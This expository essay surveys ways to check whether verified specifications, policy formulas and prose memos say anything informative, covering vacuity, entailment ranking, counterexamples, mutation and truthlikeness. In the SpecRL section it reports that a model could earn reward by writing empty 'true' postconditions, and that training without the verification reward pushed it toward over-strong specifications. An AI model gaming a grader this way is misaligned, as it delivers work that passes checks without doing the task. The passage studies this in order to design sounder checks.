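# Checking Whether Prose Arguments, Designs and Policy Analyses Say Anything Informative When No Reference Answer Exists

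## How the four checks work where outputs can be run or proved

A program, a proof or a policy memo can pass every test for errors and still be useless because it commits its author to nothing. An output is valid if it passes the check applied to it, for example if a proof checker accepts the proof or a judge finds no mistake in the memo. It is informative to the extent that it rules something out. The forecast "It will rain tomorrow or it won't" is valid, but it rules out neither outcome, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

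The difference matters more in practice now that developers often select or train large language models based on whether an automatic check accepts their answers. If an empty answer passes as easily as a substantial one, this process favours the empty one. Comparison with a known correct answer would expose the problem, but often no such answer exists. Program verification researchers have therefore built reference-free checks, which don't need one. Four of these are ordering claims by entailment, searching for counterexamples, mutation, and comparing rival candidates. They work on programs and proofs. Whether they also work on an argument, a design or a policy analysis, which nobody can run or prove, depends on what each check requires.

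### Why a verifier accepts an empty specification

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. It has a precondition, which defines which inputs it covers, and a postcondition, which defines how the output must relate to the input. A program verifier tries to prove that for every input meeting the precondition, the program's output meets the postcondition. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, both work this way. They check the program only against its specification, not against what the programmer wanted.

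A function that returns the largest element of a nonempty list could have the postcondition "the result is at least as large as every element". A correct program satisfies this weak specification, so the verifier accepts it, but for the list [3, 5] the specification also allows 6, 9 or a million. The full specification adds "and the result is in the list", which leaves only 5. The same correct program passes with either specification, and the verifier reports the same verdict. At the extreme, any program passes if the postcondition is "true" or if no input meets the precondition. Such specifications pass vacuously, because the claim excludes nothing or its condition never applies.

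This happens on a large scale. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier pipeline in which a language model writes programs in Dafny. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples, but only 5.3% of the accepted samples contained any postcondition. For the rest, the verifier had proved properties such as termination, but nothing general about what the function returns. The pipeline's own example prompt also has no postcondition, so Vempaty and colleagues blame the metric rather than the pipeline. They also report a stricter figure, 1.9%, for samples whose postcondition refers by name to something in a separate specification file. That figure reflects a convention more than emptiness, because a meaningful condition written in place fails the test, while a named condition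 that is always true passes.

Hardware engineers met the problem decades earlier. A system that never issues a request vacuously satisfies the property "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment". Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real fault in the design, the specification or the assumed environment (as recounted in Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010, *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*).

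Beer and colleagues also gave a test. A formula is vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula never changes the verdict. If the part occurs only once, a single substitution of "true" or "false" is enough to check this. In a system without requests, for example, "every request is followed by an acknowledgment" still holds when "an acknowledgment" is replaced with "something impossible". Defining vacuity took some work, even in a formal language. Later researchers found that adding an irrelevant variable to the model could turn a vacuous formula into a non-vacuous one, and Gurfinkel and Chechik were still proposing a more robust definition thirteen years after the IBM report.

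### Ordering claims by entailment

Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* describes vacuity detection as the search for properties that hold and could be made stronger without failing. A property A is at least as strong as B if A entails B, meaning that B must be true whenever A is. The full specification entails the weak one, since a number that is in the list and at least every element is at least every element. The weak one does not entail the full one, since 9 is at least every element of [3, 5] but is not in the list. Equivalently, the weaker specification admits every input-output pair that the stronger one admits.

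The weakest specification in this order is "true", which admits everything, and the strongest is "false", which admits nothing and entails every other claim. So strength alone doesn't make a specification good. The order is useful for comparing specifications that the program satisfies, where the one that excludes the most ranks highest.

Preconditions reverse the direction. A guarantee for all lists is stronger than the same guarantee for nonempty lists, so a weaker precondition makes for a stronger specification. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, write the whole comparison as four implications that the verifier itself tries to prove. With P and Q for the precondition and postcondition that a model wrote, and P₀ and Q₀ for those of a reference:

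- P₀ ⇒ P and Q ⇒ Q₀ together make the model's specification at least as strong as the reference;
- P ⇒ P₀ and Q₀ ⇒ Q together make it at least as weak;
- all four make the two equivalent.

One of their examples has the same gap as the weak specification above. A function should return a shortest list from a collection, but the model's postcondition fixes the length of the result without requiring the result to belong to the collection. For the collection {[1, 2], [3]}, the postcondition allows [9], and the program still passes verification.

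Two more proof obligations in this framework need no reference. One is that the precondition is equivalent to "false", and the other is that the postcondition is equivalent to "true". They catch only specifications that are completely empty. Neither catches the weak largest-element specification, because it excludes some outputs, such as 3 for the list [3, 5]. Showing that it is too weak requires comparing it with a second specification, either a reference or another candidate.

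Wang and colleagues applied these checks, together with a suite of test cases, to 13,716 programs that models had written with specifications and proofs for 762 tasks. Of the programs the verifier accepted, 42.3% completed all the checks without a flag. The other 57.7% are not all defective. Each attempted proof ends as proved, rejected or unresolved, and a rejection means only that the verifier completed its attempt without finding a proof, so the implication may still hold.

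### Searching for counterexamples

A counterexample is a case that meets a claim's conditions but makes the claim false, and one is enough to refute the claim. Programmers usually look for inputs on which a program breaks its specification. To test for emptiness, they look instead for a counterexample to the claim that the specification allows only the largest element as output. Input [3, 5] with output 9 refutes that claim for the weak specification, because 9 meets the specification but is not the largest element. Anyone who can compare two numbers can confirm this.

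Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, made this into a score and then into a training signal. They run an existing program on chosen inputs, record the true outputs, and have a language model propose wrong outputs that a loose specification might let through. The score of a specification is the fraction of these impossible pairs that it rejects. Their running example happens to be the largest-element function, in a version that returns −1 for an empty list:

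| Input | True output | Wrong output | Weak specification | With "is in the list" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 (the sum) | admits | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | admits | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [ ] | −1 | 99 | admits | admits |

The weak specification scores 1/4 and the other 3/4. The last pair escapes both because neither specification covers the empty list.

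In training, a model earns 0.05 if the system can extract code from its output, 0.15 more if the code compiles, 0.30 more if it verifies, and then 0.50 times the score. The weak specification therefore earns 0.625 and the stronger one 0.875. Under this formula, the postcondition "true" would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails to verify would earn 0.20. A model could learn to write "true" instead, and Huang and colleagues set the reward for such specifications to zero.

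They also ran the training without the reward for verification. The rejection rate rose from 22.24% to 29.42%, the highest of any variant, while the share of specifications that verified fell below its level before training. The model had learned to write specifications that exclude a great deal, including things its program does. This is the opposite failure from writing "true", which is valid but uninformative.

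A reference can be a worse guide than a search for counterexamples. In one of the paper's cases, a function looks for an item by name and reports whether it found one. The benchmark's reference specification rejects only two of eight impossible input-output pairs, because it constrains only the answer "found". A model trained to produce specifications that entail the reference produced one that rejects five, which was already enough for full reward. The model trained on counterexamples produced one that rejects all eight.

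The method's weakness is that any list of test cases is finite. In the evaluation by Wang and colleagues, test cases rejected 23.6% of the programs that the verifier had accepted, but only 63.2% of those that passed the test cases were provably equivalent to the reference. Running test cases is still more reliable than reading the specification. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), the language model GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications and marked as correct 49 of the 191 for which an executed test case had exposed a definite error.

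### Mutation

Mutation comes from software testing, where it is used to grade a set of tests. A tool makes copies of a program, each with one deliberate change, such as a plus replaced by a minus, and runs the tests on every copy. *Learning from Mutants* (2026) sets out the vocabulary: a test kills a mutant, or altered copy, if it distinguishes it from the original, and a mutant that no test kills survives. Mutation can also grade a specification, by checking whether the altered program still verifies against it.

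Suppose the largest-element program keeps the first element as its running answer, goes through the list, and replaces the answer whenever it meets a greater element. Here are three mutants:

1. One returns the final answer plus one, so 6 for [3, 5].
2. One replaces the answer whenever it meets a smaller element, and so returns 3.
3. One replaces the answer whenever it meets an element greater than or equal to it.

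The weak specification kills only the second mutant, while the full specification kills the first and second. Neither kills the third, and neither should, because it replaces a number with an equal number and so means the same as the original. Such a mutant is called an equivalent mutant. The mutation score is the number of mutants killed divided by the number of non-equivalent mutants, which is 1/2 for the weak specification and 2/2 for the full one. Counting the third mutant would lower the scores to 1/3 and 2/3 and wrongly suggest a gap in the full specification.

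No general procedure can decide whether a mutant is equivalent. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites estimates that equivalent mutants make up between 4% and 39% of all mutants in real software. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), the usual remedy is to detect them, exclude them and report the number excluded. It also warns against deciding equivalence by whether the check under test noticed the change. Anyone who did that could discard every mutant the check missed and give it a perfect score.

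*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applied the idea to Dafny specifications. The tool can make 40 kinds of change, ten of them derived from programmers' bug fixes, and it generated 118,458 mutants of 794 programs. On average, a program's specification killed 82% of its mutants. That figure leaves out invalid mutants and those on which the verifier timed out but includes equivalent ones, so it understates how much the specifications rule out.

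We can only guess by how much, from a sample of 284 surviving mutants that Amaral and colleagues examined by hand. This took one person eight hours. Of these mutants, 77 exposed weak specifications, 157 were equivalent to the original, and 50 allowed no conclusion. The 77 all traced back to five specifications. One was for a function that should return the elements common to two arrays. It required every returned element to be in both arrays but did not require every common element to be returned, so a mutant that always returned an empty list passed verification. The method therefore finds real weaknesses, but it produces about two false alarms for each useful mutant. The reviewer could recognise these false alarms only because the original and the mutant were short enough for a person to work out what both did.

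Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SpecSyn*, try to avoid the alarms by generating only variants that behave differently from the original. They measure the share of variants that a specification refutes, then pass the remaining variants back to the model, which writes a stronger specification. They repeat this until the share reaches a set threshold or the attempts run out. The resulting specifications were enough to prove 1,022 of 1,421 properties of open-source programs, compared with 883 for the coding agent Codex.

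### An input that separates two rivals

A surviving mutant suggests that the specification allows more than one answer, and an input on which the mutant and the original program give different answers proves it. The program that returns the largest element and the one that returns the largest element plus one both satisfy the weak specification, but on [3, 5] the first returns 5 and the second returns 6.

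Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, build their definitions on this. For a given input, consider the set of outputs that the specification permits. The specification is:

- strong, if some input meets its precondition and every such input has exactly one permitted output;
- weak, if some such input has more than one;
- vacuous, if no input meets the precondition;
- infeasible, if some input that meets the precondition has no permitted output.

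For [3, 5] the full specification permits {5}, and the weak one permits {5, 6, 7, …}.

A certificate that a specification is weak consists of a second program that also verifies against it and an input on which the two programs give different outputs. For example, one function in the data computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no gap exceeds a given distance, but its postcondition requires only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 therefore verifies too. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum gap of 1, the original returns 462. The benchmark containing the function had labelled this specification strong.

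Certifying a specification's strength requires a proof, because the certificate has to cover all inputs. The tool calls the program twice on the same input, hides the program's text from the verifier, and has the verifier prove from the postcondition alone that the two results are equal. The proof is short for the full largest-element specification. Both results are in the list and at least as large as every element, so each is at least as large as the other, which makes them equal.

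Silva and colleagues produced certificates automatically for 3,570 of 3,910 programs (91.3%) and completed the rest by other means. They found 3,323 specifications weak and 587 strong. The certificates contradicted the benchmarks' labels in 16.3% of cases. In the benchmark labelled by models, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong in single-program files were weak. In the smaller benchmark, labelled by people, 19 of the 20 disagreements were also over specifications labelled strong that were weak. Both models and people seem to miss what a specification fails to exclude, which is a reason to doubt any check that consists of reading.

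In the same data, mutation was a poor guide to weakness without the separating input. For 324 programs, the tool had a mutation score but no certificate. Treating any surviving mutant as a sign of weakness gave labels that barely correlated with the true ones (0.097, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), mainly because equivalent mutants had survived against 61 of the 72 strong specifications.

A specification that is weak in this technical sense is not always deficient. A specification for returning the largest element should permit only one output, but if a function may return any shortest list from a collection, two lists can tie, and a faithful specification then permits both.

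### What the checks take for granted

Entailment ordering needs a procedure that can decide whether one specification entails another. No procedure can decide every case in the logics that verifiers use, which is why there is a third verdict, "unresolved", but enough cases are decided for the ordering to be usable. The ordering also needs terms with fixed meanings. The formal language defines "at least every element" once, so it means the same thing in the specification, the proof and the test. If "element" could change meaning between two specifications, a proof that one entails the other would establish nothing about either.

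Counterexamples and separating inputs both require running the program. If the dispute is whether it returns 5 or 6 on [3, 5], running it on that input settles the matter. Silva and colleagues also have to assume that programs are deterministic. If one program could return different outputs for the same input, a difference between two runs would not show that there were two programs. Mutation requires all of these assumptions and two more: that a small change to a program's text usually changes its behaviour, and that there is some way to recognise the cases where it doesn't.

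Although these methods are called "reference-free", most of them use the program in place of a known correct specification. They count a mutant as faulty if it behaves differently from the original program, and an output as impossible if the original does not produce it. If the largest-element program had a bug and always returned the first element, the specification "the result is the first element" would kill every non-equivalent mutant, reject every impossible pair and be certified as strong. Huang and colleagues state that their measure concerns how tightly a specification describes the program, and cannot recover an intention that the code lacks. Silva and colleagues found a case in which a specification that people had labelled weak permitted exactly one behaviour, but not the one the task described.

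Proper references can be faulty too. Wang and colleagues screened their benchmark's 762 reference specifications, selected 61 for review and marked 36 as probably defective. After one reference was repaired, 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed against it were equivalent to the repaired version. A reviewer can use the direction of a failed implication to decide where to look first, but someone still has to judge which of the two specifications is wrong.

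### A memo on a congestion charge

Now take an output with no program behind it. A city council is considering a charge on cars that enter the centre, and an analyst writes a memo. Its central claim could take any of these invented forms:

- **S0**: the charge may affect traffic.
- **S1**: the charge will cut traffic within a year.
- **S2**: the charge will cut traffic by at least 15% within a year.
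- **S3**: the charge will cut traffic by at least 15% within a year, and buses will run faster.
- **R**, from a rival memo: the city should build bus lanes instead.

On an ordinary reading, S3 entails S2, S2 entails S1, and S1 entails S0. S0 is the memo's equivalent of the postcondition "true", because it holds whether traffic falls, rises or stays the same.

The order has a consequence for anyone who grades such claims by how likely they are to be true. If A entails B, then every case in which A is true is also a case in which B is true, and B may be true in other cases besides. In symbols,

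P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A).

A stronger claim can therefore never be more probable than a weaker one that it entails, so P(S3) ≤ P(S2) ≤ P(S1) ≤ P(S0). If the analyst gives S2 a probability of 0.5, even strong evidence about buses can raise the probability of S3 to at most 0.5. A judge who rewards only the probability of being right will always rank S0 first or tied for first, just as a verifier accepts "true" for any program. The council has to decide whether to spend money on cameras and signs, and it learns nothing from S0.

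R is outside this chain because it neither entails S3 nor follows from it, so the two memos cannot be ranked by strength. To compare two programs, one would look for an input on which their outputs differ and run both. The council has only one city, so it cannot test the charge and the bus lanes separately in the same year and compare the results.

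## The case for translating arguments into logic and ranking them by strength

The ranking of the congestion memos, from S3 down to S0, relied on an ordinary reading of four English sentences. A reader who thought "traffic" meant different things in S2 and S3 could have disputed it. Writing the claims as formulas requires settling such questions first. A solver, a program that decides whether one formula follows from another, can then rank the claims without a reference answer, and their length, tone and confident phrasing don't affect the result.

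Translating ordinary language into formal logic is laborious, but language models now do much of the work. This automatic translation is called autoformalization, and it is already used for more than code. In *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), a model turns a written policy into a logic program of facts, conditions, exceptions and outcomes, and a solver applies the program to individual cases, though the translation can leave out parts of the policy.

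Acar and Goldweber, working at Amazon Web Services, developed the idea furthest in *Safe Autoformalization* (2026). A model asked to formalize the same sentence several times often produces formulas with different meanings. Acar and Goldweber choose between these formulas by comparing their strength.

### A graph of candidate formulas

Their running example is the security policy "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A model might offer four readings:

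- **TLS_JWT**: every request uses mutual TLS, a protocol in which client and server show each other certificates, and also carries a signed token (a JWT) that authorizes payments.
- **TLS_IP**: every request uses mutual TLS and comes from an approved network address.
- **TLS**: every request uses mutual TLS.
- **CRED**: every request carries some valid credential, such as a key, a token or a certificate.

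The solver compares every pair of formulas, merges those that entail each other, and draws an edge from u to v wherever u entails v but v does not entail u. Edges run from TLS_JWT and TLS_IP to TLS, and from all three to CRED. No edge joins TLS_JWT and TLS_IP, because each includes a requirement the other lacks. The formula "false" goes at the strongest end and "true" at the weakest.

Each edge carries two formulas that describe how its ends differ. The co-residual, v ∧ ¬u (v and not u), describes the situations that the weaker formula v allows and the stronger formula u rules out. On the edge from TLS_JWT to TLS, these are the services where every request uses mutual TLS but some request lacks the token. The residual, v ⇒ u (v implies u), is the least that one must add to v to recover u. The solver computes both formulas from the pool of candidates alone, so the same graph works for any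 context.

### Two searches and the gap between them

A company that enforces the policy needs a sufficient formula, one where anything that passes also satisfies the policy. Its best choice is the weakest sufficient candidate, since anything stronger forbids harmless configurations. A customer who relies on the policy needs a necessary formula, one that the policy guarantees. The strongest necessary candidate is best for the customer.

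The search for the weakest sufficient candidates moves from stronger candidates to weaker ones. Write s for the policy and c for the context. Suppose u and c together are known to entail s, and the next candidate is the weaker v. Every situation that satisfies v satisfies either u or v ∧ ¬u. The first case is already covered, so the only remaining check is whether (v ∧ ¬u) ∧ c entails s. The search for the strongest necessary candidates starts from the weakest and moves to stronger ones. If s and c together entail v, they entail the stronger u exactly when they also entail v ⇒ u. The candidates where the two searches stop form the sufficient frontier and the necessary frontier.

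A solver cannot answer these questions because the policy and its context are in English, so a language model answers them. Acar and Goldweber call this role the entailment oracle.

Suppose the service takes card payments over an open network, and an industry standard requires proof of authorization for each payment. No list of approved addresses covers all the legitimate traffic, so TLS_IP is impossible here. The downward search therefore skips TLS_IP and starts at TLS_JWT, where it stays because dropping the token would lose the required authorization. The upward search goes from CRED to TLS to TLS_JWT. Both frontiers contain only TLS_JWT, so "authenticated" means TLS_JWT in this context.

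Now suppose the context says only that the service needs two independent layers of authentication. The downward search accepts both TLS_JWT and TLS_IP and can weaken neither. The upward search reaches TLS and stops, because the policy requires a second layer without saying which. What lies between the frontiers is the ambiguity residue:

TLS ∧ ¬(TLS_JWT ∨ TLS_IP) ∧ c

It describes services where every request uses mutual TLS, but neither the token nor the address list covers every request. We can then ask the person who wrote the policy whether some other second layer counts. A confidence score would have shown that the candidates disagree, but not what they disagree about.

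The searches can also reveal when a formula can be satisfied because there is nothing to check. One AWS rule requires logging for all methods of an "API Gateway stage". Of ten candidate formulas, four required every method to have logging if the stage has any methods, and three required the stage to have methods and all of them to have logging. A stage with no methods satisfies the first version, but AWS counts a stage with no logging configured as a violation. A majority vote picks the first version, while the downward search stops at the second.

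### Why small questions are safer

Acar and Goldweber prove that if every "yes" from the oracle is correct, every formula on the sufficient frontier is safe to enforce, no matter how poor the pool of candidates is. Only a wrong "yes" can let a violation through, because a wrong "no" just stops the search early, at a formula stricter than necessary.

For each edge in the graph, the model judges a single difference that the solver has already written out. One could instead ask the model whether each candidate entails the policy, then keep the weakest that does. A perfect oracle would give the same result either way, but this second method requires the model to compare a whole formula with a whole sentence and notice every way they might differ. Separate answers about whole candidates can also contradict each other. For example, the model might pass a weak formula and fail a stronger one that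 implies it.

To test this, Acar and Goldweber took 64 safety properties of AWS resources. For 44 of them, all the candidates were equivalent. On the other 20, they compared four ways of choosing among the candidates. They determined what each property actually allows by deploying configurations that conform to it and configurations that violate it. Universal Self-Consistency, one of the competing methods, shows a model all the candidates at once and asks it to pick the most consistent one.

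| Way of choosing | Matched the expert's choice | Safe but stricter | Unsafe | Rejected every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment Graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Same oracle, no graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Majority vote was therefore unsafe in 25% of cases and Universal Self-Consistency in 10%. The last row is the most informative comparison because it uses the same model and removes only the graph. However, it somewhat overstates the graph's advantage, because without the graph the model rejected every candidate in six cases. The graph program cannot do this, since it starts from the strongest candidates without checking whether they are sufficient. That did no harm in these 20 cases, where every pool held a safe candidate.

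It did some harm in a larger test. Acar and Goldweber added two altered versions of each property, and the candidates disagreed on 152 of the resulting statements. A model flagged 13 of the graph's selections as suspect, and the researchers inspected those by hand. In ten cases no candidate was strong enough, so the program should have returned nothing. The other three were oracle mistakes that produced unsafe formulas. Two of these formulas accepted "enabled" as the encryption setting, although only "ENABLED" turns encryption on. There may be more such mistakes, because nobody inspected the 139 selections that the model passed, and that model was also the oracle.

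The automatic part of the same test checks only whether a selection is at least as strong as the oracle's frontier, so a rule that joins all the candidates with "and" passes in all 152 cases. This weakness matters more for memos than for cloud security. An access policy that is too strong blocks some configurations, but an analyst rewarded for passing this test would learn to claim everything at once.

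### The memo in the graph

Let d be the percentage by which traffic falls within a year of the charge, negative if traffic rises, and let b stand for "buses run faster". The four claims then become:

| Claim | Formula | What the next weaker claim also lets in |
|---|---|---|
| S3 | d ≥ 15 ∧ b | d ≥ 15 ∧ ¬b |
| S2 | d ≥ 15 | 0 < d < 15 |
| S1 | d > 0 | d ≤ 0 |
| S0 | d > 0 ∨ d ≤ 0 | nothing weaker exists |

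A solver would immediately confirm the order S3, S2, S1, S0, from strongest to weakest. The co-residuals in the third column are useful in themselves. If the analyst retreats from S2 to S1 under questioning, the council can see that the memo now allows a fall of 1%. The solver can also prove that S0 is empty, so nobody has to rely on a judge's impression. This example is the strongest case for the view, provided that the formulas mean the same as the original sentences.

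R, the rival memo's call for bus lanes, still can't be ranked against S1, S2 or S3. If traffic fell by 20% and buses sped up, but bus lanes would have been a waste of money, S1, S2 and S3 would be true and R false. If the charge failed but bus lanes would have worked, R would be true and the other three false. So no edge joins R to any of them in either direction. R's only edge leads to S0, which every claim entails.

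Formal methods researchers have the same problem with specifications. When two candidates keep different guarantees and neither set includes the other, *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) retains both and leaves the choice to a person who knows the application. When one specification has the weaker precondition and another has the stronger postcondition, *KaPilot* (2026) combines that precondition with that postcondition and runs the verifier on the result. An analyst could likewise combine the weaker assumptions of one memo with the stronger conclusion of another, but would have no verifier to check whether the combined argument still holds.

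### A number for content

A number would at least put every claim, including R, on one scale. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, define one. They list every complete description of a small world and measure a sentence by what it excludes. Their example is a census of three people, each male or female and young or old, which gives 64 possible descriptions. "The first is a young man and the second a young woman" holds in four of them and excludes 60. If all 64 are equally likely, its content is 60/64, or about 0.94. In general,

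cont(s) = 1 − P(s),

where P(s) is the probability of s before any evidence comes in.

A claim is never more probable than one it entails, so it never has less content than that one. The measure therefore agrees with the solver wherever the solver can rank two claims. Suppose the probabilities of S0, S1, S2 and S3 are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. Their contents are then 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, which reverses the ranking by a judge who rewards only the chance of being right. The measure can also rank R once someone turns it into a factual claim such as "bus lanes would cut traffic by at least 10%". If that claim has a probability of 0.6, its content is 0.4, which puts it between S1 and S2.

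The drawback is that somebody has to supply the probabilities. Carnap and Bar-Hillel get theirs from symmetry, because their census treats all people and all properties alike, but there is no agreed list of equally likely futures for a city. A councillor who thinks bus lanes are hopeless might give the claim a probability of 0.1, and it would then count as far more informative than S3.

By design, the measure also doesn't depend on whether a statement is true. A contradiction, which Carnap and Bar-Hillel describe as "too informative to be true", has the maximum content of 1 because it excludes every possibility.

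This measure works less well for arguments than for forecasts. The sentence "17 × 19 = 323" has content 0, and so does any conclusion relative to premises that entail it. An analyst who derived a surprising result from figures the council already had would score 0 for it. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accept this, because they are measuring what an ideal receiver who sees every logical consequence at once would learn from a sentence. They grant that such a sentence can be very useful in another good sense of "information". Much useful analysis is informative only in that other sense.

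### Stronger by irrelevance

Suppose the analyst correctly adds to S2 that the roof of the town hall has exactly 48,112 tiles. The longer claim entails S2, but S2 doesn't entail it, so the solver ranks the longer claim higher. If the added claim had a prior probability of 0.001 and is unrelated to traffic, the content rises from 0.5 to 1 − 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.9995. Adding the claim about buses, which the council might care about, raised the content only to 0.6.

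Putting known facts into the context solves part of the problem. If the council already knows the number of tiles, then S2 and the context together entail the longer claim, so adding that number doesn't make the claim stronger. But adding a fact the council doesn't know still makes the claim stronger, even if the fact is useless to the council.

An Entailment Graph would drop the claim about the number of tiles, because its downward search looks for the weakest sufficient formula. Without that claim, the formula also allows situations with a different number of tiles, which make no difference to a policy about payments or logging. But the search can drop the claim only because it can check each step against the policy. When there are only two memos, there is no policy to check against, and padding raises a memo's rank by strength.

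### Two analyses that each contain an error

So far the order has ranked claims by how informative they are. The council also wants to know which memo is nearer the truth, and in practice both will contain mistakes. Karl Popper proposed a comparison that uses only entailment and truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), he divided a theory's consequences into the true ones, its truth content, and the false ones, its falsity content. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if it has more truth content without more falsity content, or less falsity content without less truth content.

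In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that Popper's definition of truthlikeness can never rank one false theory above another, even though it sounds like what any careful reviewer does. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives the proof in two steps for two false theories, A and B.

1. Suppose A has a true consequence a that B lacks. Since A is false, it also has some false consequence f. Then "a and f" is false and follows from A. It cannot follow from B, because then a would too. So A has an extra false consequence as well.
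2. Suppose instead that B has a false consequence g that A lacks, and let f again be a false consequence of A. "If f, then g" is true, because f is false, and it follows from B, because g does. It cannot follow from A, because A entails f and would then entail g. So B has an extra true consequence as well.

If one false statement has a true consequence that another false statement lacks, it also has a false consequence that the other lacks, and vice versa. Suppose traffic falls by 10% and buses do run faster. S2 and S3 are then both false because they make the same mistake about traffic, but S3 is also right about the buses. Popper's comparison still can't put S3 ahead, because S3 itself is a false consequence of S3 that S2 lacks. Or suppose a second memo repeats S2 and adds another error, that the charge will pay for itself within a year. S2 alone should be better. But the second memo entails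 "if traffic falls by 15%, the charge will pay for itself", which is true only because traffic doesn't fall by 15%. S2 doesn't entail this, so the comparison can't put S2 ahead.

Two analyses of any substantial length will usually each contain at least one error, so the comparison fails exactly when the council needs it. It also gives no credit for near misses. No false theory ranks above a logical truth, so if traffic falls by 14.9%, S2 does no better than S0.

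Comparing theories by their truth content alone, as Popper was tempted to do, always ranks the stronger of two false theories as closer to the truth. By this measure, an analyst who knows that a memo contains an error can improve it by adding any further claim, true or false. Philosophers call this the child's play objection.

Fine (2019), in *Some Remarks on Popper's Qualitative Criterion of Verisimilitude*, defends Popper's comparison as a Pareto criterion, which ranks A above B only if A is better in some respect and worse in none. On that reading, leaving some pairs unranked is not a defect, but the council still has no ranking.

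### What the replies need

Most philosophers who worked on the problem after 1974 blamed it on counting every logical consequence. For example, the memo implies "If traffic falls by 15%, the charge will pay for itself", but no reader would credit the memo with that claim. One group therefore counts only relevant consequences. If these are the basic claims, S3 ranks above S2 because it has one more truth, and S2 ranks above the memo with two errors. But a claim such as "either traffic falls or buses run faster" has no basic consequences, so it would count for nothing. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner also count disjunctions of basic claims, and weight them. *Verisimilitude and Content* (2007) instead starts from a new account of what belongs to a theory's content.

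Relevance depends on who is asking. *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information* (2025) retells Luciano Floridi's example of a man who phones a garage and reports that his wife left the car lights on overnight and the battery is flat. The report is false because he left the lights on himself, but the mechanic needs only the part about the battery.

Romero (2026), in *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, turns this into arithmetic. Each elementary claim gets a value between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the facts and a weight for its relevance, and the score is the weighted average. Suppose the 15% forecast has a value of 0.7 and a weight of 3, the claim about buses has a value of 1 and a weight of 1, and the claim about tiles has a value of 1 and a weight of 0. The memo scores (3 × 0.7 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.775, and the padding about tiles no longer affects the result. But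 a memo that mentioned only the buses would score 1, because the average includes only the claims the analyst made. Romero therefore distinguishes the score from coverage, and offers no unique method for choosing the weights.

Another family of replies, begun by Tichý and Risto Hilpinen, measures how closely the possibilities that a claim allows resemble the actual one. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy, and a possibility's distance from the truth is the number of these features it gets wrong. A claim's distance is the average over the possibilities it allows. "Hot, rainy and still" is false, but its distance is 1, so it is closer to the truth than the empty "hot or not hot", at 1.5. Popper's account could not rank them this way. However, averaging also means that saying less can bring a claim closer to the truth. "Hot or dry" and the weaker "hot or dry or windy" are both true,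 but the first has a distance of 1.5 and the second about 1.4.

Every adjustment that removes this problem creates another. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The compatibility of the approaches* reports that if a measure averages distances in this way and always ranks the stronger of two truths closer to the truth, it ranks every falsehood no better than a tautology. Ilkka Niiniluoto's compromise combines the distance to the nearest possibility a claim allows with a sum of the distances to all of them. It rewards strength among truths and still ranks some falsehoods above a tautology, but it violates a principle that seems hard to deny: if every possibility a claim allows lies at the same distance from the truth, the claim should lie at that distance too.

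Miller's objection to the whole approach applies to translation into logic because the number of errors in a memo depends on the vocabulary used to describe the outcomes. If traffic falls, buses speed up and revenue meets its target, a memo that is wrong only about traffic makes one error, and a memo that is wrong about all three makes three. But the same outcomes can be described with the statements "traffic falls", "buses speed up if and only if traffic falls" and "revenue meets its target if and only if traffic falls". In that vocabulary, the first memo makes three errors and the second makes one. The solver's ranking doesn't change, because entailment between the memos is the same in both vocabularies.

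Some philosophers answer that certain predicates pick out real features of the world and others are artificial. Tichý denied that the two vocabularies express the same propositions. The council needs neither answer, because it can list the outcomes it cares about before it reads the memos. That list would supply a standard that is not in the formulas or the solver.

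## The case for grading arguments and critiques when conclusions cannot be checked

If the council can't rank two memos by entailment, it can still ask people to judge the arguments in them. People may disagree for years about whether the city should choose the charge or the bus lanes, but both sides might agree on the smaller question of whether a particular objection to the charge is a good one.

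In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) built a test for language models based on this idea. They call a question conceptual if nobody has access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Most philosophical questions are conceptual, as are parts of many policy questions, such as what makes a voting rule fair.

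### Why an argument may be easier to grade than its conclusion

Their example is utilitarianism, the theory that the best action is the one with the best consequences for everyone's total well-being. Suppose Alice defends it. Bob objects that our moral intuitions in cases such as the trolley problem seem to depend on more than consequences, and that the theory runs into trouble when the amounts of well-being are infinite.

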